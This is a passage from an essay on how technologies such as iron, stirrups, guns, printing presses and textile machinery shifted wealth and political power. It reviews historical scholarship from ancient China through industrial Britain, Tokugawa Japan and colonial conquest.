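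Iron ore, by contrast, is common almost everywhere. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued in *What Happened in History* (1942) that cheap iron made farming, industry and war more democratic, because peasants could afford metal tools to clear land and ordinary men could afford weapons to match those of bronze-armed nobles. His argument is an early version of Orwell's rule.

The evidence supports Childe's claim about access better than his claim about power. Iron tools did spread widely, although early iron was often no better than good bronze and smiths needed centuries to master it. But the Assyrian kings built a feared empire with iron weapons, and Rome conquered the Mediterranean with them. Greek citizen soldiers had more say in government than most people of their time, yet they still wore bronze helmets.

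China's rulers were able to control iron even though its ore was common, because smiths cast it in large furnaces at a few sites, which were easier to supervise than scattered village forges. In 117 BC the Han emperor made ironworking a state monopoly to pay for his wars. At a court debate in 81 BC, critics complained that the government's tools were expensive and bad.

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup produced feudalism, the system in which lords gave land to warriors in return for military service. Stirrups and a high saddle allowed a rider to hold a lance under his arm and strike with the whole weight of the horse. Such a warrior needed armour, several horses and years of training. According to White, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw the stirrup's military potential in the early eighth century and seized church land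 to support a class of mounted fighters.

Peter Sawyer objected in 1963 that White had very little evidence for this use of the lance in Martel's time. In *Charles Martel, Mounted Shock Combat, the Stirrup, and Feudalism* (1970), Bernard Bachrach pointed out that stirrups are rare in Frankish graves of the period and that Frankish campaigns depended heavily on foot soldiers and sieges. Even the Bayeux Tapestry, made more than three centuries later, shows many Norman horsemen throwing their spears or stabbing overarm. Chinese and steppe riders had used stirrups long before the Franks without developing the same system of landholding.

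White had anticipated part of this criticism, writing that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. This is reasonable, but it means that the rise of feudalism has to be explained by whatever led the Franks to use the device as they did. A weaker claim still holds, which is that once heavy cavalry dominated European battlefields, its cost helped keep military power in few hands.

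### Cannon, fortresses and muskets

Gunpowder weapons reached Europe from China in the early fourteenth century. By the mid-fifteenth century, cannon could break the high, thin walls that had helped nobles and towns defy their kings. A siege train required foundries, gunners, powder and hundreds of draught animals, so few subjects could match a king's. In 1453 guns helped the Ottomans take Constantinople, whose land walls had kept out attackers for a thousand years.

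Italian engineers then designed a fortress that could withstand cannon, with low, thick walls backed with earth and angled bastions from which defenders could fire along every face. Geoffrey Parker, in *The Military Revolution* (1988), argued that these fortresses transformed war. An attacker had to surround one for months, with enough men to hold off a relieving army, and a defender had to garrison dozens of them. Armies therefore grew, and so did the taxes and bureaucracies that supported them. The cost of fortresses could ruin a small state. Siena spent so much on its new walls in the 1550s that it had too little left for an army, and it lost its independence in 1555.

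A musket was fairly cheap, and a recruit could learn to use it in weeks, whereas an archer needed years. But it was slow and inaccurate, so commanders needed hundreds of men firing together in trained ranks. Michael Roberts, who introduced the idea of a military revolution in a 1955 lecture, put this drill at its centre. Many people could obtain a musket, as Orwell noted, but an army of musketeers needed wages, food and powder for months on end. In the seventeenth century this favoured whoever could tax or borrow, whether or not they were kings. The merchants who governed the Dutch Republic borrowed cheaply and held off Spain, then the strongest power in Europe, for most of eighty years.

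Historians dispute the timing, causes and results of the military revolution. Clifford Rogers placed the important changes in the Hundred Years War, when infantry and then artillery overturned older ways of fighting, long before the new fortresses appeared. Jeremy Black argued that armies grew most after 1660, and that stronger governments made larger armies possible rather than the reverse. David Parrott, in *The Business of War* (2012), showed that private contractors raised and supplied much of the fighting force, so a large army was not necessarily under a ruler's firm control. J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), doubted that the revolution explains European expansion. Europeans in Asia and Africa before 1750 usually fought in small numbers, depended on local allies and deferred to the stronger states there.

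These objections weaken the idea that guns alone created the modern state, but they leave intact the more modest claim that each new gun or fortress made its owner's rivals spend more to stay as safe as before. The rivals were much like the two states in the prisoner's dilemma when both race. Rulers who could not keep up lost territory, and few could safely stop unless their rivals did too.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

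Japan eventually slowed its gunmaking. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Guns helped the warlord Oda Nobunaga win at Nagashino in 1575 and helped his successors unify the country. In 1588 one of those successors, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, spears and guns. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603, supervised the main gunsmiths and required official permission for orders.

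In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan proved a society can turn back from an advanced weapon. By his account, Japan had perhaps more guns than any other country in the late sixteenth century and then largely returned to the sword. He attributed this partly to the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, who disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman and valued the sword as a symbol of rank. He added that the samurai were numerous enough for their preference to matter and that Japan was hard to invade.

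Specialists objected that Japan had never given up the gun. The shogun and the regional lords kept arsenals and units of gunners. Rebels at Shimabara in 1637 and 1638 had firearms, and the government used cannon against them. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes villages with many guns, which farmers treated as tools for driving off boar and deer. Officials licensed and counted these weapons rather than abolishing them, and villagers seldom turned them on the authorities in the many protests of the period. The lasting policy was therefore to limit who could make, own and use guns, and for a long time Japan stopped improving them. More people had access to guns than Perrin suggested, although the shogunate kept military power in few hands.

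The limits may have lasted because one government ruled Japan and no foreign rival threatened it. The first condition clearly helped. Japan had more than 200 lords with armed retainers, and any of them might have gained by rearming in secret. But the shogun allowed each domain only one castle, made the lords spend alternate years in his capital and kept their families there as hostages. A lord who honoured the limits could expect the shogun to punish one who did not, an assurance that no authority in Europe could give France and Spain.

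The second condition has better evidence, because it changed. After its invasions of Korea failed in 1598, Japan fought no major foreign war for more than two and a half centuries. China and Korea did not threaten it, and European states were too far away to send large armies. In 1853 an American squadron steamed into Edo Bay with modern guns. Within a few years the shogun and the lords were buying foreign weapons. By 1868, when domains with modern rifles helped to overthrow the shogunate, limits that had lasted for over two centuries had collapsed.

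China's experience suggests that peace mattered more than the rules. Tonio Andrade, in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), attributed much of China's military lag behind Europe to a long period with few serious wars from the middle of the eighteenth century. Improvement slowed there even though China had nothing like Japan's system of hostages. The shogun's limits may have been easy to keep partly because hardly anyone needed better guns. Japan is a single case, so historians cannot fully separate the effects of peace from those of unified rule, but unified rule did not preserve the limits once a foreign threat appeared.

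### The printing press

Printing was harder to contain than guns, which are useful only if they are at hand when fighting starts. People could still read a printed book after the printer had fled and the police had broken up the press. Johannes Gutenberg opened the first European movable-type press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, traced the technology's spread to 205 cities by 1500, by which time the price of books had fallen by two-thirds.

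Gutenberg tried to keep his printing method secret. Good type needed a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and when one of his partners died, he sent a servant to dismantle a press and destroy the evidence. The first known published instructions for casting type appeared only in 1540, but apprentices had carried the knowledge abroad long before then, and printing was so new that no guild had rules against them. Money was a bigger obstacle than secrecy. A full set of equipment cost between four and ten years of a craftsman's wages, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500.

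Dittmar found that cities with early presses had grown no faster than similar cities before 1500, but grew 60% faster in the century afterwards. Because printers might have chosen places that were about to prosper, Dittmar estimated the effect using each city's distance from Mainz, which affected how soon a printer arrived but had no significant link with earlier growth. On this estimate, an early press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth between 1500 and 1600. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg had no comparable effect.

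The simpler estimate attributes 18% of the century's city growth to printing, and the one based on Mainz attributes 68%. These are so far apart that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Ports gained most, probably because merchants there could use printed manuals on arithmetic, currencies and bookkeeping, while inland cities gained little. Some of the growth could have been zero-sum. Early modern cities had more deaths than births, so they grew by attracting migrants, who might otherwise have gone to another city. Both percentages assume that presses did not slow growth elsewhere.

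Competition kept a few printers from holding on to the gains from printing. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar followed more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities from 1454 to 1600. When an owner-manager died early, the firm's output fell sharply, but new firms entered and the city's market stayed more competitive for a long time afterwards.

England's rulers restricted that competition. In 1557 Queen Mary gave the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, control of almost all printing. The Crown gained a body that would search for illegal presses, and the company's members gained protection from rivals. This hurt readers and would-be printers. A decree of 1586 confined presses to London, apart from one each at Oxford and Cambridge, and another in 1637 limited master printers to about twenty.

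The system depended on a government able to enforce it. When king and Parliament fell out and Parliament abolished the court behind the decrees in 1641, the number of pamphlets rose sharply. One London bookseller, George Thomason, collected about 22,000 pamphlets and newspapers over the next two decades. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643 and passed a new act in 1662, but let it lapse in 1695. Members complained about the company's monopoly and clumsy enforcement at least as much as they defended free speech. Printers soon set up in provincial towns, and newspapers multiplied.

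The Ottoman Empire took much longer to print in its main language. Jewish refugees from Spain opened a press in Constantinople in 1493, and Armenian and Greek printers followed, but the first book printed there in Ottoman Turkish appeared only in 1729. Its publisher, Ibrahim Müteferrika, had the sultan's permission to print works on subjects other than religion.

Many historians blame the delay in Ottoman Arabic-script printing on bans that Sultan Bayezid II supposedly issued in the 1480s and Selim I in 1515. Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) found no surviving decree and traced the story to later European writers. Low demand may explain part of the delay. Few people could read, and skilled scribes supplied those who did. Müteferrika published only 17 titles, and many copies sold slowly. The script may also have slowed adoption, since Arabic needs far more pieces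 of type than Latin because its letters change shape as they join.

Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin (2012), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, proposed a political cause for the Ottomans' late adoption of printing. The sultans relied on religious scholars to declare their rule legitimate, and cheap books would have weakened the scholars' hold on learning. Guns posed no such danger, and the Ottomans had adopted them early. This explains the different treatment of guns and printing better than a general hostility to new things does. However, the political cause is hard to separate from weak demand, since few people learn to read where books are scarce.

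## Who gained from machines inside industrial countries

In Britain after 1760, machines threatened people who spun, wove and threshed by hand. Few of them could vote, and no ruler's legitimacy depended on their approval. The Ottoman sultans, by contrast, had reason to protect the scholars whom cheap books threatened.

Machine-made cloth eventually became cheap enough for almost anyone to wear. A pound of fine cotton yarn sold for 38 shillings in 1786 and for less than 7 in 1807. Far fewer people could own the machines, because although the first spinning jennies fitted in a cottage, later machines needed a mill and a water wheel or steam engine, which cost more than a spinner could hope to save. The British Parliament also banned the export of many machines, which limited foreigners' access for a time.

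### Wages and profits

In Britain, wages lagged far behind output for about two generations. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12% and did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

The gains from machines went mainly to owners of capital. Profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to around half. Labour's share was back to about 60% by around 1900.

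Allen argues that machines made capital scarce. Each new industrial job needed equipment, as well as housing and streets in a growing town, and employers could do little to substitute labour for this capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and capital can replace each other, at about 0.2 in 1810. At that level, if labour became 10% cheaper relative to capital, employers would use only about 2% more labour for each unit of capital. Because capital was scarce, better technology raised the return on it, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%.

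Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. Investment grew as profits grew, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise with productivity. Population growth made the shortage of capital worse because there were more workers to equip and house. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

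The model matches the timing of the change well, although Allen did not build that timing into it. He concludes that the wars with France and the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high until 1846, were incidental. That goes too far, because a model can fit the data without them even if expensive food did hold down real wages. Allen also argues that wages could not have kept pace with productivity, since growth depended on the savings of property owners. This assumes that nobody else, such as the government, could have financed the investment.

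The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes the figures. He calculates that real wages grew faster than Allen's source suggests and that output grew more slowly, which would make workers the main winners. Allen replies that Clark's price index replaced some good data with worse data, and that his output figures rely on rents for new lettings, which exceed average rents when prices are rising. The pause still appears, in a milder form, if Clark's wage figures replace the ones Allen used, and it disappears only if Clark's output figures are used as well.

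Neither set of averages describes a typical worker very well. There were about 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s, and by the early 1830s they earned less than half what weavers had earned in 1805. Many other people worked longer hours in dirtier towns for the same real wage.

### Why inventors shared their designs

Inventors often received little of the profit from their inventions, and some gave their designs to competitors. *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2019) explains why sharing designs could make sense while an old technology was still in use.

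In a hypothetical example, weaving a yard of cloth costs 10 cents by hand and 6 cents on a power loom, and one mill owner finds a way to do it for 5. While there are too few power looms to supply the whole market, hand weavers stay in business and the price stays near 10 cents. The owner makes about 5 cents a yard whether or not a rival learns the method, and the rival may offer an improvement in return. Once there are enough power looms to supply the whole market, competition pushes the price down to 6 cents. The owner then makes 1 cent a yard by keeping the method secret and nothing by sharing it. Secrecy therefore gains rival mill owners nothing at first, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may enter one later.

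American power looms followed this pattern. William Gilmour, a mechanic from Scotland, built a successful loom in Rhode Island in 1817, did not patent it, and charged another mechanic $10 for the drawings. Grateful manufacturers later raised $1,500 for him. The Boston Manufacturing Company patented its loom but soon lost interest in selling licences. A licence brought in a single payment of $15, while a loom in the company's own mill earned over $200 a year. Rivals could not expand quickly because few mechanics knew how to build and run the machines. By 1835, weaving a yard of coarse cloth took 79% less labour than on a handloom. Power looms had taken over the market for coarse cloth by 1833, and after that inventors patented their main improvements.

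American steelmakers who used the Bessemer process, which blows air through molten iron, shared their know-how from 1867 to 1877, stopping at about the time their rails made up more than half the market. Engineers in Cornwall resented James Watt's strict enforcement of his steam engine patent, and after it expired in 1800 they seldom patented their own improvements. Bessen and Nuvolari estimate that royalties on the original patents were less than 1% of profits for the power loom and less than 3% for steel.

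These cases were chosen because sharing occurred, so they aren't evidence of how common it was. The steelmakers shared only with fellow members of a patent pool, which closed to newcomers in 1877. In the American cases, mill owners and steel companies gained most, along with a few engineers whose skills were scarce.

The American economist William Nordhaus made a much broader estimate in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He compared productivity growth in American business between 1948 and 2001 with profits above a normal return on capital. He concluded that innovators kept about 2% of the value they created and that most of the rest reached consumers through lower prices.

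That figure is an average, and a single successful firm may keep far more. It also depends on what counts as a normal profit, and it credits innovators with all productivity growth, though some came from elsewhere. It covers only one rich country, in a period later than the first factories. Even if it is right, 2% of an enormous sum can make a few people very powerful, and the estimate does not measure how the other 98% was divided between rich and poor.

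### The Luddites and the law

In 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire began to break stocking frames in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The frame had been invented more than two centuries earlier, and the knitters objected to how some employers used it to cut wages, hire people who had served no apprenticeship and sell shoddy stockings that undercut good ones. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, workers attacked newer machines that finished or wove cloth.

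Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800, so workers had few lawful ways to pressure employers. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron opposed the change and defended the knitters in his first speech in the House of Lords. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for crimes including the murder of a mill owner, robbery and an attack on a mill. Parliament soon reduced the penalty for frame-breaking to transportation to a penal colony, but restored the death penalty in 1817.

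Machines spread partly because they were productive and partly because the state used force on behalf of their owners. The Luddites won some temporary wage increases but no lasting say in how employers used machines.

### From threshing machines to parliamentary reform

Farm labourers revolted in much larger numbers in 1830. Threshing, the work of beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. Starting in Kent that August, labourers burned barns, broke machines and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". There were about 3,000 incidents in all.

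Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect, so Caprettini and Voth also estimated it using soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer Swing riots, but before 1830 they had about as much unrest as other parishes. On this estimate, each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler analysis.

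The larger number is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is probably so high because most machines left no record. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had an advertisement for one. If the records are equally incomplete everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine actual machines, and the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large. The effect also seems to have been about three times as strong far from manufacturing towns, where labourers could not easily find other work.

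The riots then affected an election. Before 1832 at most 3% of the English population could vote. Most of the new industrial cities had no members of Parliament, while Dunwich, a port that had largely fallen into the sea, had two members and about 33 voters. The Whig party wanted limited reform and the Tories opposed it. In March 1831 a reform bill passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301, and the government called an election that became a referendum on the bill.

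In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They estimated that each riot raised the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier election results and local conditions. The average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, and by this estimate the riots accounted for 5.2 points of the increase. They describe that as about half, though it is nearer two-fifths.

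Their other methods gave larger effects. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that did not, the difference was about 14 points. They also used travel time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began, to predict how many riots each constituency would have. This method gave an effect of 2.5 points per riot, enough to explain the whole increase. But travel time from Sevenoaks may also reflect other regional differences, and once they accounted for latitude and longitude, travel time predicted the riots too weakly to estimate the size of the effect.

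The direction of the effect is more certain. The riots had no significant link with the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them took place, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect on the 1831 results. Voters seem to have reacted to riots near their homes. It is less certain that they acted from fear, because the riots could also have persuaded them that the Tories had governed the countryside badly.

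Together, the two studies make it likely that anger among people who lost work to a machine helped bring about political reform. Those people gained little power themselves. The new Whig government crushed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only a few. The reform of 1832 did not give farm labourers the vote.

The rioters may have had more success against the machines. Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas that had riots, but the published article omits this finding.

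### Why the vote widened

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that ruling classes gave the poor votes rather than just money because of a commitment problem. The poor can threaten revolution only at certain moments, and once the danger passes, the rich have no reason to keep paying them. Voting rights are harder to take back, and they change who makes later decisions.

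In an invented example, an elite has an income of 100 a year, and workers could get 30 a year permanently by overthrowing it. If workers can revolt only one year in five, the elite will pay them only in those years. Even if it hands over all 100 each time, they get an average of 20 a year. Workers who value next year's income at more than 87.5% of this year's would rather revolt. If the vote would bring them 35 a year, they prefer it to revolution, and the elite keeps 65. But if workers could revolt every second year, occasional payments could average 50 a year, and the elite could prevent a revolution without giving up any power. Workers who are always organised may therefore get higher benefits but no vote.

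The Reform Act of 1832 fits the theory only in part. Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", but the act raised the electorate only from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters owned property. Two years later Parliament made poor relief harsher. If the act prevented a revolution, it probably did so by separating the middle class from the workers rather than by promising the workers a share of the wealth.

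Other accounts give revolution a smaller role. Some historians and political scientists stress peaceful campaigning, or the demands of newly rich manufacturers for protection from the state. Others stress that some of the elite could gain from extending the vote. A party may expect new voters to support it, for example. Politicians may also want a larger electorate because it makes buying votes with personal favours too expensive, which shifts spending towards services that benefit everyone, such as sewers.

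Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared these explanations using the Commons vote of March 1831, which the bill won by one vote. Members from areas with urban violence were more likely to support the bill, but rural riots had no such effect. This is compatible with the effect of rural riots on the election a few weeks later, because voters lived in the constituencies and most members did not. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than violence, and some members voted for reform because their counties would gain seats. Fear may have counted for more in May 1832, when unrest in the cities helped persuade the king to support the bill against the House of Lords.

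The threat of revolt did not always win workers the vote. The Chartists, a mass movement for votes for all men, presented petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, the second with over three million signatures. Parliament rejected all three, and the government had enough troops and police to resist the movement. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives gave the vote to many urban workers, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals, although a crowd had also broken down the railings of Hyde Park the year before. Farm labourers gained the vote in 1884, when revolution seemed remote.

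### Workers and soldiers who were needed

By then many workers had a different source of power, because the economy could not run without them. If an employer can replace a striker for an extra 2 shillings a week, the striker can hardly demand more than that. If there is no replacement and the stoppage costs the employer 20 shillings a week, the striker can ask for nearly 20. Machines could do the work of handloom weavers and threshers, but employers had no replacement for coal miners. When about a million miners went on strike in 1912, Parliament passed a minimum wage law for the mines within weeks.

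Workers could benefit from being needed only if they were free to bargain. The cotton mills of Lancashire depended on enslaved people in the American South, who could not bargain because their owners kept them at work by force. British workers could use the power that the new industries gave them only after Parliament legalised unions in 1824 and later protected strikes.

Armies may have given ordinary men similar leverage. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could move and supply them. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made mass armies less desirable. The French Revolution made little difference to the share of people under arms, although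 many historians credit it with creating the mass army.

A government that needs millions of soldiers has a reason to offer them something, and it also arms them. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, after a war in which many soldiers had been unable to vote. But the study measured the size of armies, not the rights of soldiers, and the two are only loosely connected. Britain had no conscription when it widened the vote in 1867 and 1884. Prussia had conscription from 1814, but until 1918 its state elections gave the votes of the rich far more weight than those of the poor. Britain's 1918 act also excluded women under 30, including many who had made shells for the war.

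### The decline of the landed aristocracy

For a long time, the great landowners became poorer only relative to others. Rents rose slowly until the 1870s, but profits rose much faster. In Allen's figures, land's share of national income fell from 22% in 1770 to 10% in 1860. How much this hurt a landowner depended on how much he cared about his wealth relative to a cotton manufacturer's, which is the relative weight *w* applied to classes instead of states. Many landowners also shared in the new wealth because they owned coal seams or land where cities were growing.

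Landowners suffered absolute losses later, after 1870, when railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe and British rents fell. Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, so landowners had no tariff to protect them.

Landowners' political power lasted longer than their economic lead. The 1832 Reform Act abolished many of the small constituencies whose members they had chosen, and the secret ballot of 1872 stopped them from checking how their tenants voted. Even so, they held most of the seats in the Commons until the 1880s. The House of Lords could block legislation until 1911, when it gave up its veto because the government threatened to create enough new peers to outvote it. The same threat had got the Reform Act through in 1832.

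## How machines spread between countries, and why some rulers blocked them

While British manufacturers were catching up with the landowners, they also wanted to keep their lead over foreigners. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws passed between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery.

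### Britain's export bans

Foreign governments were recruiting British workers. For several decades John Holker, a Catholic exile born near Manchester, helped the French government learn how English industries worked and entice experienced workmen to France. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes the British laws as a response to this recruitment.

Samuel Slater, the best-known emigrant, left England without being recruited by a foreign agent. He had learned cotton spinning in a Derbyshire mill, and he decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded another textile mechanic. According to American Heritage, he did not tell even his mother until a few hours before he sailed in September 1789, and the ship's manifest listed him as a farm labourer. He then offered his services to Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant whose spinning machines did not work. Housman's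 *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System* dates the first yarn from Slater's mill to December 1790 and counts 167 textile mills in the state by 1815. The first workers at Slater's mill were children aged 7 to 12, according to the National Park Service.

According to Atlas Obscura, historians now doubt the popular account that Slater rebuilt the machines entirely from memory, because he had them running within about two months and may have reused some of Brown's. The English courts had already cancelled the patent on the design, so anyone in Britain could copy it, but taking the knowledge abroad was still illegal.

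Brown had lacked someone who knew how the machines should run. In 1783 a spinning mule, a machine for finer yarn, reached Philadelphia from England, but a local mechanic tried and failed to assemble it. Jeremy concludes that a new kind of machine was of little use at first without an informed mechanic, although later improvements could spread through drawings or models.

Customs officers could not stop workers from taking what they knew abroad. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a parliamentary committee found in 1824 that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop a determined worker from leaving. The committee also found that many emigrants were afraid to return for fear of punishment, so the law was keeping some skilled workers abroad. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration that year.

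The ban on exporting machines lasted until 1843, but machines could still leave Britain in several ways. From the mid-1820s the Board of Trade could license exports, and its president, William Huskisson, preferred to let heavy machines go and hold back light, ingenious ones. Exporters could freely ship "tools", which included machines for making other machines. In the Commons debate of 1841, also in Hansard, one member compared this to giving foreigners the tree while refusing to send them the fruit. Another described an exporter who had got 500 banned blades for finishing woollen cloth out of the country by calling them chaff cutters.

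British machine-makers said that smuggling added an average of 25% to the price of cotton-mill machinery. At that rate, a machine that cost £100 in Manchester would cost a foreign mill owner £125. The higher price was a handicap for foreign mills, but it also meant that a foreign workshop could sell a copy for £120. By 1841 France, Belgium, Switzerland, Prussia and Russia all had machine-making works, many of them using English tools.

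*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a study of the Board of Trade's records, found that Britain's ban on exporting machinery became increasingly contradictory and hard to enforce. The ban probably slowed some rivals down. A new linen-yarn mill in Ghent cost about £8 a spindle, while better machinery cost £5 or less in Belfast, though more expensive coal and iron in Belgium explain part of the difference. The ban also helped one group within Britain at the expense of another. In his 1832 chapter *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage complained that Parliament had sacrificed the makers of machines to their users.

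Competition from Britain, as well as secrecy, held foreigners back. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, by the economist Réka Juhász, compared regions of the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars, when fighting disrupted trade with Britain more in some regions than in others. Mechanised cotton spinning grew more in regions better protected from British goods. So French spinners could get machines even in wartime, but many could not compete with British yarn while they were learning to use them.

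### Technical books in Japan

After 1843 anyone with enough money could legally buy a British spinning machine, yet most of the world still did not industrialise. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that language was a large part of the reason. They searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages and found that 84% of those available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

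People who read only Japanese had trouble learning about the new machinery from books. In the 1850s an adviser planning Japan's first cotton-spinning mill had to have an English book translated into Dutch, which he could read, and the translation took a year. Japanese had no words for most of the machinery, so translators needed to agree on new terms.

Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's government founded an Institute of Barbarian Books, which published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862. A much larger dictionary with more technical vocabulary followed in 1871. Translators made new words from Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew. The telegraph, for example, became *denshin*, or "electric message".

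Private publishers in Japan had little reason to pay for technical translations, because a rival could paraphrase the result and sell it for less. Juhász and colleagues found that at least 74% of the translators of technical books published between 1870 and 1885 had worked for the government. Only eight Western technical books had appeared in Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 there were 608.

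Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, but around 60% by 1896. To test whether books had contributed, one study compared the wording of each industry's technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A close match meant that British inventions had a lot to offer the industry. The match was close for textiles and poor for charcoal-making. Japanese industries with a match one standard deviation closer had export growth 12 percentage points a year higher, and productivity growth 1.2 points higher. This pattern appeared in Japan only after technical books became plentiful. It also appeared, more weakly, in countries that used one of the four main technical languages, but not in the rest of the world on average.

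The timing is good evidence that neither free trade nor political reform was enough, since Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and made most of its major reforms by 1875. It is weaker evidence that books made the difference, because new schools and banks can take ten years to affect exports, and a growing textile industry creates demand for textile manuals. Juhász and colleagues say only that access to technical knowledge may have been necessary, not that it was sufficient.

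### Steamships, quinine and machine guns

Countries that did not industrialise risked losing their independence as well as falling behind in income. Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argued that scholars had focused too much on why Europeans wanted colonies and too little on how they got them. New technology made conquest much cheaper, so governments attempted conquests they would once have thought too expensive.

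Steamships let navies fight far up rivers. In the First Opium War, shallow-draft iron steamers such as the *Nemesis* towed British sailing warships up the Yangtze. In 1842 the fleet reached the river's junction with the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and China soon accepted Britain's terms.

In tropical Africa, disease was a greater obstacle than distance. When the merchant Macgregor Laird took two steamers up the Niger in 1832, 39 of the 48 Europeans on board died, mostly of fever. In 1854 William Baikie led another expedition up the river and gave his crew quinine every day to prevent malaria. All the Europeans survived. Quinine comes from the bark of the cinchona tree, which grew only in the Andes. Governments there tried to keep the tree to themselves, with no more success than Britain had with its machines. British and Dutch agents got seeds out, and Dutch plantations in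 Java eventually supplied most of the world.

Breech-loading rifles and machine guns then made many battles one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army killed about 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men.

Headrick's account fits Africa and China better than India, most of which the British had conquered before they had quinine or machine guns. Even at Omdurman, most of the soldiers on the British side were Egyptian or Sudanese, so the victory also depended on recruiting local men. The weapons could also spread. Ethiopia's emperor Menelik bought modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, and in 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. But most of the peoples Europe conquered lost power through contact with the new technology, even if they later gained from medicine or railways.

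### Invention or wide adoption

Britain lost its industrial lead, although British inventors had produced many of the machines. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) argues that adopting a technology widely matters more than being first. This differs from a common explanation for such changes, in which a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and taking monopoly profits until others learn to copy it.

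Ding's argument is about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and have uses in many industries. Electricity is the standard example. A practical industrial dynamo existed in the 1870s, but electricity had little effect on overall productivity until about fifty years later, after factories in many industries had reorganised around it. By then rival countries had the invention too, so the advantage went to the country with enough ordinary engineers to install and adapt it.

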